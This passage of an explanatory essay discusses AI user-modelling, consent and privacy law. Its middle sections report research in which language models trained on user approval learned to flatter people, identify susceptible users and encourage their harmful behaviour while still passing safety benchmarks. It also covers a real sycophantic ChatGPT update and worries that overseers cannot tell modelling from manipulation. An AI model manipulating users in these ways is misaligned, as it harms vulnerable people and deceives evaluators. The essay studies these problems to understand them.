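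Competition makes the restriction harder to keep, because if one developer accepts a less useful system, others can sell a better one. Shah thinks the restriction might work if the world co-ordinated strongly, or if a single developer got far enough ahead to stop everyone else. But that developer's AI would still have to help it act internationally without predicting how anybody would respond.

### Where Garrabrant and Shah disagree

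Garrabrant and Shah discussed this question in 2021 and agreed on much of it. Both thought that modelling people is close to manipulating them, and that some tasks, such as marketing, require far more modelling of people than others, such as physics. Both also doubted that anyone would succeed in making the world safe with AI that knew only science.

Shah first argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people are used to train it. Garrabrant pointed out that alignment researchers usually want trainers to judge how a system reasons as well as whether its answers are right, and that those judgments carry a lot of information about the trainers. Shah accepted this for physics. He guessed, with a number he said he had made up, that such feedback might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, but add perhaps 1% in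 a system for sales or marketing.

They disagreed mainly about oversight. Garrabrant had come to worry less that a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, and more that overseers looking inside it could never tell which it was doing. He thought that with 20 years' work they might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, so he wanted to draw the line between those two. Shah was much more hopeful that people could detect manipulation directly, by examining a system's internal concepts or testing what it would do in other circumstances.

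Shah also thought a science-only system would become more frightening as it grew more capable. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, and so have a reason to learn about the people who controlled those resources. It might learn quickly, and its developers would have no experience overseeing how it behaved towards people. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever. He favoured exploring it because he was pessimistic about every available plan, while Shah preferred to improve the plan that developers were likely to follow anyway.

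### Systems trained on human writing

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human-made text and video. Developers of the leading systems chose human text. A language model learns to predict what people write, and it can predict an apology or a lie better if it represents what the writer believes and wants. It is therefore too late to avoid human models in general-purpose assistants, and removing those models afterwards would involve all the difficulties of the behaviourist genie.

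The proposal still makes sense for specialised systems. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, which does not need to model people. An independent audit is also possible when something other than human opinion can check the answer, which is not the case for a sick-leave email. For example, flattery has no effect on a program that verifies mathematical proofs, even if a language model wrote the proof, though people still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant.

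An assistant that models people in general can still know little about each user, and some of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons support keeping it that way. Mind crime and unexpected agents give only weak support, since those risks depend on how detailed a model is, and a note that someone is anxious is too simple to suffer or make plans. The risk of threats is a somewhat stronger reason, because a record of a user's fears would help anyone who wanted to pressure her.

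The arguments about audits and manipulation are strongest when an assistant models the individual user. The woman with the fever acts as an auditor when she chooses between drafts. An assistant that knows her can win her approval with what works on her in particular, rather than with whatever pleases most people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

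### Two ways to please

Williams and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users to see what happens when a model has information about its judges. In one setting, resembling therapy, they made as few as 2% of the users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward replies that encouraged harmful behaviour. The models learned to identify these users from their backgrounds and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. The models trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training improved test scores in some cases but had little effect on the models' behaviour.

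The users were simulated, and the susceptible ones were fairly easy to spot from their descriptions, although the result held even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it happens in commercial products.

The models could single these users out only because they had clues about who the users were. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when most of these clues are missing. They trained a small model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied, from none to half, the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. The Reddit community had judged half of these people to be at fault.

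Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training made the model 3 to 4 points more likely to tell an at-fault poster that they were not in the wrong. The model still distinguished the two groups as well as before, but it applied a lower standard to everyone. Asking for honesty hardly helped. In the runs where a quarter or half of the users sought validation, these endorsements rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, compared with 13 points for those who made no specific request.

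When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly targeted users who wanted validation. It endorsed them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less than it had before training. Hiding users' goals had therefore protected validation-seekers from special treatment, but it had harmed people who wanted the truth. The uniform shift produced by hiding goals should be easier to catch because it affects testers as well as users, but standard benchmarks missed it too.

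Something similar may have happened in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people, fuel their anger and endorse their doubts. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of users make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

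A profile can change a model's replies without further training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular invented person. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Agreement rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

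In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) also found that models agreed with users more when they had memory profiles. Agreement rose by 16 to 45% in three models but did not change significantly in another. However, how well a model understood its user made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that only a matching profile had much effect. It is therefore unclear whether accurate insight causes the problem or whether a profile mainly prompts a model to be agreeable.

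### Changing someone's mind

The evidence that user models help AI persuade people is weaker than the evidence that they lead it to agree with people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed political issues with 76,977 British adults. Giving the models information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than a basic instruction to persuade did. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a similarly modest outcome.

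Personalisation can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, the models could learn about people from the conversation even without a profile, so the comparison shows how little the extra information added, not how persuasive a model would be if it could not adapt to the person at all.

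*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment on feelings, gave a more worrying result. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets debated a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. People rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale in those conversations. Across all conversations, including those after the researchers had disclosed the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% without.

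The comparison chatbot had neither the data nor the instruction to infer a state, so the instruction alone might explain some of the difference. The sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more confident. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots that adapt to their users, influencing people can be ethical if it helps them towards their own aims and they know enough about it to refuse. The hidden sensing met neither condition.

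### When privacy and safety recommend different designs

Both privacy and safety give developers reason to keep detailed profiles of users out of training, but they do not always favour the same design. A reward model that pools the judgments of thousands of raters raises few privacy concerns, but for Kumar and Garrabrant it is a central example of the safety problem. A clinic's appointment software may hold hundreds of diagnoses, so a leak would be serious, but the software cannot manipulate patients because it can only sort them by date.

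If a detailed user model never left the woman's phone, her employer and the company's staff would not learn her fears from it, but the assistant could still use it to tell her what she wanted to hear.

Testing creates a more direct conflict. To find out whether an assistant treats susceptible people differently, testers need to know who is susceptible. Testing with simulated users intrudes on no one, but it can reveal only the weaknesses that testers thought to simulate. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers may have to inspect suspicious replies from the conversations used in training. If an assistant learned from real users, those conversations would include private ones with its most vulnerable users.

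## What would consent to being modelled require?

A company that wants to search private conversations for signs of harm could ask the people who wrote them for permission. Consent can make an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong someone, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate. But the patient has to know roughly what the surgeon will do and be able to say no. The first condition is especially hard to meet when a model makes inferences about a user, because neither the user nor the company can list in advance what it will conclude.

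### Agreeing before anyone knows to what

Under most privacy rules, a company explains what it does with people's data, and each person's agreement then permits nearly all of it. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this approach privacy self-management and argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012) that it gives people little real control. His *Murky Consent* (2024) describes most privacy consent as a fiction, whether companies assume it from silence or ask for a click. Hardly anyone reads the notices, and in one experiment simplifying them had almost no effect on how well people understood them. In a Pew survey, 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential.

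Even someone who understood every word of a privacy notice would struggle to foresee what could be inferred from their data, because data analysis is meant to find what isn't obvious. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he doesn't know enough to decide confidently whether to use a home assistant device. Caution may not help much either. Wang and colleagues simulated mental-health chats in which a model recovered private details even though the simulated users were told to guard them.

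Solove points out that people decide about disclosures one at a time, but the harm often comes from combining them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users are depressed, and that a woman sends five messages, each of which a depressed user is twice as likely to send as anyone else. If each message is independent evidence, the chance that she is depressed rises from 10% to 18% after the first, and then to 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. No single message is strong evidence on its own, so there is no obvious point at which she should have stopped.

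Refusing to be modelled can put people at a disadvantage. A user who turns off an assistant's memory has to explain her circumstances again in every chat, and an employee whose firm has built its work around an assistant may not be able to refuse at all. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues decided that help with emails was worth more than "the cost of violating my personal boundaries". The word "violating" suggests that the participant may not have accepted this freely, despite having made a choice.

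Sometimes a company could infer something that a person doesn't know about herself. Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026), in *From Defense to Advocacy*, call such facts her blind spot, and give the examples of a risk of addiction and a likelihood of bankruptcy. A company can't get specific consent to such an inference without revealing it. The question "May we conclude that you are at risk of alcoholism?" raises the idea, and a company that asks it has probably already drawn the conclusion. Genetic clinics can avoid this problem by asking patients before a test which kinds of result they want to hear. An assistant could similarly ask every new user whether it may draw conclusions about her health. It would have to ask everyone, because asking only users who showed signs of a problem would give them a hint.

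Wei and colleagues propose software that works for the user and shows her what others could infer about her, so that she can use or suppress it. They have not built a full system. The software would have to draw the inferences itself, so a user who preferred not to know about her risk of addiction might learn of it from her own software.

Solove would keep consent, because without it governments would decide which trades people may make with their data, and some people make those trades gladly. But he would treat it as "murky consent", a weak licence that regulators can overrule. Companies would have duties to obtain it properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid exposing anyone to unreasonable risk. This approach suits inference better than relying on a single click, because the duties still apply to conclusions that nobody foresaw. But to respect people's expectations,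 a company has to know what they expect a model to infer.

### What people thought of inferences about themselves

A May 2026 study by Monteiro and colleagues provides some of the best evidence on this. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, most of whom used language models every day. Each uploaded a ChatGPT history to the tool that produced the sick-leave example. The tool analysed up to 100 recent conversations, using at most four of the user's messages from each, and on average drew 411 inferences from 208 messages.

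The participants explored the results without having to show them to the researchers. In each of six categories (identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals), they picked one inference that stood out, and the tool added the one it had scored as most sensitive among the rest. This gave 215 inferences, 12 for each participant except one, who had 11. Participants rated each inference on five-point scales for qualities such as accuracy, usefulness and intrusiveness. They then gave an interview and sketched how they would want to control access.

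The 18 participants were more curious than distressed. Asked how the inferences made them feel, they rated "interested" 4.3 out of 5 on average, and "upset" and "afraid" 1.7 each. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0, and one participant compared the tool to a journal. Still, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman read a conclusion about her perseverance under strain, based on her chats about caregiving and heavy coursework. It brought back memories of that time, and she was taken aback by how much she had shared with OpenAI.

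Some of the discomfort came from misrepresentation. Participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case the tool took a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, and in another it treated a single request as a habit. Participants rated another 15 inferences as accurate but uncomfortable. Their examples included one that touched on gender identity and others that revealed unpublished research.

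Discomfort also came from uses that people had not expected. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of them were not worth the system knowing. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Inferences that people found intrusive got an average comfort rating of 3.2 when they were expected and 1.7 when they were surprising. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the conclusion, but she had not expected the tool to reach it from her chats.

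Participants trusted advertisers and outside tools much less than the company that runs the assistant. The table shows their average comfort with each use, out of 5.

| Inferences | Provider, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target ads | Outside tools, to act for the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

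Many participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the provider and had made no agreement with anyone else. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy rated the provider 3.6 on average. However, each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people distrusted advertisers or disliked advertising. About half the participants did not clearly distinguish outside tools from advertisers.

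A sample of 18 can show that a reaction exists and why people have it, but not how common it is. Fourteen of the 18 participants disliked at least one inference. Even in a random sample of users, that result would be compatible with a rate of about 55% to 91% among all users. This sample was not random, since the researchers recruited through their university, social media and referrals, and people who would hate to upload their chats presumably stayed away. The 215 ratings provide less information than ratings from 215 different people would, because each participant gave about 12 of them. The comparison between recipients is more reliable, since the same people rated the same inferences for each recipient.

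The participants' curiosity did not amount to consent either. They saw the conclusions in a session they could stop at any time, which also showed them the messages behind each conclusion. They might have felt differently about an assistant that had used the same conclusions for months without telling them.

### Forming, keeping and passing on

Monteiro and colleagues conclude that people judge an inference separately when a system forms it, keeps it and passes it on. The woman with the fever might be happy for the assistant to notice her anxiety while it drafts the email, want it to forget this afterwards, and be appalled if a company selling sleeping pills found out. She could not express all three preferences with a single "I agree".

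Participants had typed the messages themselves, but they did not regard that as permission for the tool to turn a task into a lasting claim about them. One had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the tool listed acting as an interest. Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing users each new inference with the evidence for it, and letting them accept or reject it before the assistant uses it again. By then the system has already made the inference, so the user is consenting only to its being kept. Reviewing 411 inferences at ten seconds each would also take more than an hour, and the tool had read only part of each history. Consent to forming inferences has to come earlier and be less specific, for example through a setting that limits the assistant to using a message only for the task at hand.

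Consent to keeping an inference can be specific, because the system can show the user what it inferred. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, found that participants wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could use true ones and let those about a passing situation expire. They also struggled to manage information that a model had inferred but they had never given. Withdrawing consent should therefore involve more than deleting a chat. If a woman deletes three conversations about sick leave but the assistant keeps a note that she is "often ill", she still has the problem she objected to and has lost the evidence she would need to dispute the note.

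Huang and colleagues point out that passing an inference on "cannot be undone", which is a reason to make consent strictest at this stage. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted the provider to ask every time. But many revealing messages, such as an order for a low-salt meal, would never trigger a request for permission.

### People described in someone else's chats

The woman's manager has not agreed to anything. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *IDP-Bench*, call this interdependent privacy, meaning that what becomes known about one person depends on what others share. They mention a journalist who pasted other people's WhatsApp messages into a chatbot for help with an article. There is little research on people in this position. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants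 that were built around one user but came to affect other people. Of the 123 instances they recorded of another person's involvement, only eight concerned people described in a user's messages or files.

When a woman wants an AI assistant's help with a difficult manager, asking the manager for consent would be worse than not asking. The request would tell him that she had been writing about him, and a right to refuse would let him stop her from getting help. People discuss difficult bosses with friends without permission, but a friend doesn't usually hear from thousands of the boss's acquaintances or keep notes on what each one said. If six of his staff use the same assistant, the company that runs it could combine their complaints into a profile of a bully and link it to his own account. Since the company can't sensibly ask him, the protection has to come from limits on what it does. It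 can use what she says about him to help her, without keeping conclusions about him or combining them with anyone else's.

An assistant would have to recognise when another person has a stake in the information. Hussain and colleagues gave eight freely downloadable models 97 invented scenarios, such as sharing a group photo or a contact list. Six of the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time when asked whether the information belonged to several people. Five scored below 77% when asked whether sharing it was appropriate. But the right answer was always yes to the first question and no to the second, so a model could have scored 100% without reading the scenarios. The models also came from older families, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

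*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) reports a more informative experiment, in which an assistant in a virtual world had profiles of the people it served. When one person asked about something another had never said aloud, the assistant revealed the answer 47.5% of the time. An instruction to use only what people had said aloud cut this to 24.4%, and a stricter one, which described each profile as confidential, cut it to 8.8%. But under the stricter instruction, the assistant also answered only 20.5% of questions about what the other person had said openly, down from 75%.

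### Simulations of named people

Other people can also question a user model directly. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer questions as that person. The simulations matched people's answers to a long-running social survey about 69% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, people matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the researchers described the simulations as 85% as accurate as the people.

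Later results have been more mixed. In 2025, Peng, Toubia and colleagues reported 19 studies of such "digital twins". The twins reproduced individual answers with about 75% accuracy, but simpler simulations based only on demographic facts did equally well. The correlation between twins' and people's answers was only about 0.2, although detailed personal information improved it. A twin can therefore seem convincing without capturing much of what distinguishes someone from similar people.

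Park's participants agreed to their interviews and received payment, but that consent covers a simulation less well than it covers a transcript. A woman who doesn't want to discuss abortion can decline the question in an interview, but her simulation will answer it for anyone with access, along with questions nobody had thought of when she signed the form. Park and colleagues planned to restrict access to individual simulations for reasons like this. A stronger safeguard would be to let participants list subjects their simulation must not discuss, though someone could still guess the woman's view on abortion from her simulation's answers about religion.

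Anyone with enough of a person's emails or posts could build a cruder model of her without interviewing her. She would not have consented to this, and might never find out if, for example, an employer used the model to rehearse a pay negotiation with her.

### Patients who cannot answer

Consent is most clearly impossible to get when someone is unconscious or has advanced dementia. Doctors then usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly about 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model trained on material such as the patient's emails, posts and medical records. It would predict what that particular patient would want, whereas earlier proposals relied mainly on what similar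 patients tend to want.

One objection is that nobody can check the model's answer for patients who can no longer answer themselves. Developers could test the method on people who still can, but healthy people often misjudge what they would want if they were ill, and the model might learn their misjudgments. Critics also doubt that ordinary emails contain much evidence about whether someone would want a ventilator or feeding tube. Defenders can reply that relatives deciding for a patient face the same difficulties, and may also be exhausted, grieving or in line for an inheritance.

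Mainz, who defends inferences from legitimately obtained information, has raised a different objection to preference predictors. Patients may care how others work out what they want, and some would not want an algorithm to do it even if it got the answer right. Asking people while they are well would address this better than having the model predict whether they object, since they might object to that prediction too. An adult could sign a form specifying which of her records a predictor may use and whether her daughter can overrule it. She would then have given actual consent to the modelling, though not to any particular treatment.

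When a patient cannot communicate and never consented to being modelled, the argument for predicting their preferences is that somebody has to decide for them, and a relative's guess is also an inference about their mind. This argument does not apply to people using a chat assistant, because the assistant can ask them.

### Modelling everyone

Some alignment proposals would involve modelling far more people than a few patients. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. To do this, it would need to predict how everyone's values would change on reflection. If someone hides a belief from her family or is ashamed of a desire, the AI would probably have to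 examine it closely.

In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposed a method for working out a single person's preferences. It starts from the judgments people make about situations they imagine, as when someone pictures herself confronting her manager and feels that it would go badly. Armstrong treats these judgments, which take place in the person's own mental models, as partial preferences. His method would collect many of them, give weight to what the person thinks about her own preferences, and combine everything into one utility function, which assigns a score to every possible outcome. This is one answer to his proof with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. Because the method uses private thoughts as its input, a system could not carry it out in full without examining them.

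Nobody could collect informed consent from eight billion people for either project, and some would refuse. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the extrapolation is supposed to address this by following people's wishes about how to extrapolate them. If people would object to some way of modelling them, the AI should find this out and avoid it. He also considered a "last judge", a person who could review the result and veto it. A veto would protect humanity from a disastrous outcome, but the AI would already have modelled everyone by then.

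### Can a model give consent for the person it models?

These proposals all rely at some point on hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would have given if someone had asked. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a man would have sold his painting for $100 last Monday, a buyer still can't take it today without asking, even if he leaves $100. Doctors rely on something similar when they operate on an unconscious stranger, but they assume only that she would want to live, which hardly requires a model of her in particular.

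Using a model to predict whether people would consent also creates a problem of timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 people would refuse to let a system model them, and that the system correctly identifies 180 of them and stops modelling them. If it made those predictions from their private messages, it had to model all 200 to predict whether they would object. Predicted consent therefore comes too late to justify making an inference, though a predicted refusal can still be a reason not to keep or share one.

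The answer also depends on what the model's designers assumed. Suppose the woman says she doesn't want software to assess her fears. A system could treat this as one of her values, or as a bias she would drop if she understood how helpful the software was. Her behaviour may fit both explanations equally well, just as the pantry owner's empty bags could be explained by liking crisps or by giving in to temptation. Designers who consider privacy worries irrational could build a model that predicts nearly everyone would consent on reflection. Checking that prediction against the same model would add no evidence.

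A check has to come from outside the model, and the simplest is to ask people and treat an actual refusal as final, even if the model predicts they would agree after more thought. Someone who refuses to be modelled by an assistant loses little, because they only get a less personal service. Refusing has a more serious consequence under coherent extrapolated volition, where a person whom the AI does not model has no say in what it does. The AI could still use what it knows about people in general to take account of her, but that would represent her least well where she differs from everyone else.

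## What does the law say about inferred mental states?

Refusing to be modelled protects someone only if she can make the company respect her refusal. Privacy law gives people some power to do this, but legislators wrote most of it for data that people provide or devices record, and few laws mention conclusions about what someone thinks or feels. Some rules cover these conclusions because of the data behind them, and others because of what they reveal or how someone uses them.

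Horiuchi tests the rules on two matched job applicants. In each case, an employer receives a score that labels the applicant emotionally unstable. Software calculated one applicant's score from brain signals that a wearable device recorded, and the other's from the applicant's writing and old online posts. The label, the range of accuracy, the hiring decision and the time the employer keeps the score are the same. Both applicants could lose the job for the same reason, but they do not have the same legal protection.

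### Brain signals

By late 2025, four American states had passed laws protecting neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’*. In *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly explains that it protects this data because people who wear a neural device cannot choose which signals to disclose, are unlikely to understand how much anyone can decode from those signals, and may reveal things they do not know about themselves. People who type to a chat assistant choose their words, but the other two reasons also apply to them, and the bill does not cover them.

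Lawyers also disagree about how much neural data the bill covers. It adds "biological data" to the state's list of sensitive data, requires that such data be used or intended for identifying people, and counts neural data as biological data. Horiuchi thinks the identification requirement applies to neural data, but the law firm Hunton points out in *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* that the definition of neural data does not include it. If Horiuchi is right, the bill might not cover a company that used a headband only to score the mood of someone it had already identified. The bill's preamble supports Hunton's reading, since it lists neural data separately and states that such data always contain information that may link them to a person.

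California has treated neural data as sensitive since January 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) repeat the statutory definition, which excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". This rule therefore doesn't protect the applicant whose writing was used to produce the score. A later California bill on brain-computer interfaces failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*.

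A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution directs legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. As Horiuchi notes, the amendment does not set general rules for inferences from other sources.

Rules based on the source of the data are easy to apply, because a company knows whether it uses a sensor and an inspector can check. They also don't restrict ordinary human guesses. But an employer could avoid the rules by replacing a sensor headband with software that infers mental states from applicants' posts.

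### What the conclusion reveals

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so it probably covers both applicants' scores. Article 9 gives stricter protection to the kinds of data it lists, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies may not process these unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

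In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that Article 9 of the GDPR can also cover data that only indirectly reveal the sensitive information listed there. Lithuanian law required certain people in publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published declarations online with the names of spouses and partners. Article 9 does not list partners' names, but readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The Court held that publishing such names counted as processing sensitive data.

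The ruling brings inferences within Article 9, but Horiuchi points out that it creates no general category for mental states, so an inference must still concern one of the categories the article lists. "Has an anxiety disorder" is about health, while "is afraid of her manager" probably isn't. "Emotionally unstable" could be a diagnosis or a remark about temperament, and the applicants' protection may depend on which the employer meant. A broad reading of the ruling would also be a problem for companies, which would need an exception for a great deal of ordinary data, because a grocery order or a sick-leave email can reveal something about health.

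Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer cannot avoid it by having someone approve every score without thought. Under guidance that European regulators have endorsed, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to reach a different result. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A firm that sells instability scores to employers could be in the same position.

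The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained*. For inferred mental states, the important question is whether Article 9 would still cover data that reveal a listed fact only indirectly, through inference. Limiting the article to data that reveal such a fact directly would undo the 2022 ruling.

### Profiles in California

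The applicant not covered by California's neural-data rule can use another part of the same law. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes, predispositions or "psychological trends", as Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing* explains. Bonta and Lee (2022) concluded in the California attorney general's *Opinion No. 20-303* that people have a right to see inferences that a business generates internally. The opinion does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets, according to Reed Smith's *CCPA’s “right to know” includes inferences drawn from personal information*. An employer might therefore have to tell an applicant what it inferred about them, but not reveal a trade-secret formula used to infer it.

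Getting rid of the label may be harder. The regulations describe the right to correct as covering inaccurate information that a business maintains about a person, which could include an inference. They describe the right to delete as covering information that the business collected *from* the person, and an employer's conclusion about an applicant is not collected from the applicant. Terms.Law takes the right to delete to cover inferred profiles too. Even if the right to correct applies, someone whom software rates 73% likely to be unstable can't easily show that the percentage is wrong.

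California also requires some businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal information before they begin. The regulations give the example of an employer that films job interviews and lets emotion-recognition software decide whom to hire. The employer must weigh the risks to applicants' privacy against the benefits, and may consider harms such as shame, fear and "feelings of violation". Businesses that were already using personal information in these ways have until the end of 2027 to complete an assessment.

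The matched applicants may be treated differently here too. The employer who uses the headband handles sensitive data and would normally need an assessment, but the employer who scores writing might not. The software has not replaced human decision-making if a recruiter understands the score, reviews the other evidence and can overrule the score. Another rule covers inferences about applicants' mental health or predispositions, but only those based on "systematic observation", and a single scan of old posts may not qualify. The employer who scores writing would still need an assessment if the score counted as information about health.

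### Emotions at work and at school

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI even if the person consents. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The overview *EU AI Act prohibited practices* summarises the other bans, including one on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

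The ban on inferring emotions does not specify a kind of data, but the Commission's guidelines limit it to biometric data, such as faces and voices, because the Act defines emotion recognition that way elsewhere. Under this interpretation, an employer may use software to look for nervousness in an applicant's cover letter but not in her voice. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could disagree.

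The ban may not protect even the applicant with the headband, because it covers emotions, and emotional instability is a lasting disposition. Both scores could still fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment. Those rules require measures such as risk management and human oversight, but the deadline for companies to comply has been moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

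The delay comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged and added two bans, one on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and one on those that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

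The regulation also addresses part of the conflict between privacy and testing. A new Article 4a allows developers to process sensitive data to detect and correct certain biases, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may not pass the data on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

### One standard for every source

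UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to Horiuchi, UNESCO asks governments in paragraph 17 to apply the same ethical principles to all data that allow inferences about mental states, whether or not the data come from the nervous system. In paragraph 83, it recommends flexible rules tiered by risk. In paragraphs 85 and 86, it asks governments to consider treating all such data as sensitive, and addresses companies that require people to hand over the data to get a service or that use the data for targeted advertising without consent.

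A brochure from UNESCO's national commissions about the Recommendation gives eye tracking, heart-rate variability and skin conductance as examples of the additional data. These are all bodily measurements, so governments might hesitate to include chat logs, though the wording Horiuchi describes is broad enough to cover them.

UNESCO's Recommendation asks for specific limits on neural data, including a ban on using the data for manipulation in recommender systems, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports. The Recommendation is not binding, so an applicant can't sue an employer for ignoring it, but legislators could use it as a starting point.

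### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed a new legal right in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that European data protection law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, because it gives people much less control over the conclusions of an analysis than over the data that go into it. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, for example, the Court of Justice held that applicants could see the personal data in their files but had no right to the legal analysis based on them. In 2017, the Court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, but that the candidate can't use the right to correct data to change wrong answers.

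Their right would apply to high-risk inferences. These include inferences that damage someone's privacy or reputation, and predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but that somebody uses for important decisions. Before relying on one, a company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
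- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

The employer who scored an applicant's posts would have trouble with all three requirements. It would have to defend using posts written for friends, show that emotional stability matters for the job, and prove that the software can measure it. The last would be hard because models' estimates from Facebook posts only weakly matched people's own descriptions of their personalities. Even a very accurate score could fail the first two requirements. Under the proposal, someone would still have to decide what counts as an acceptable basis, and people disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about privacy.

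### Horiuchi's trigger

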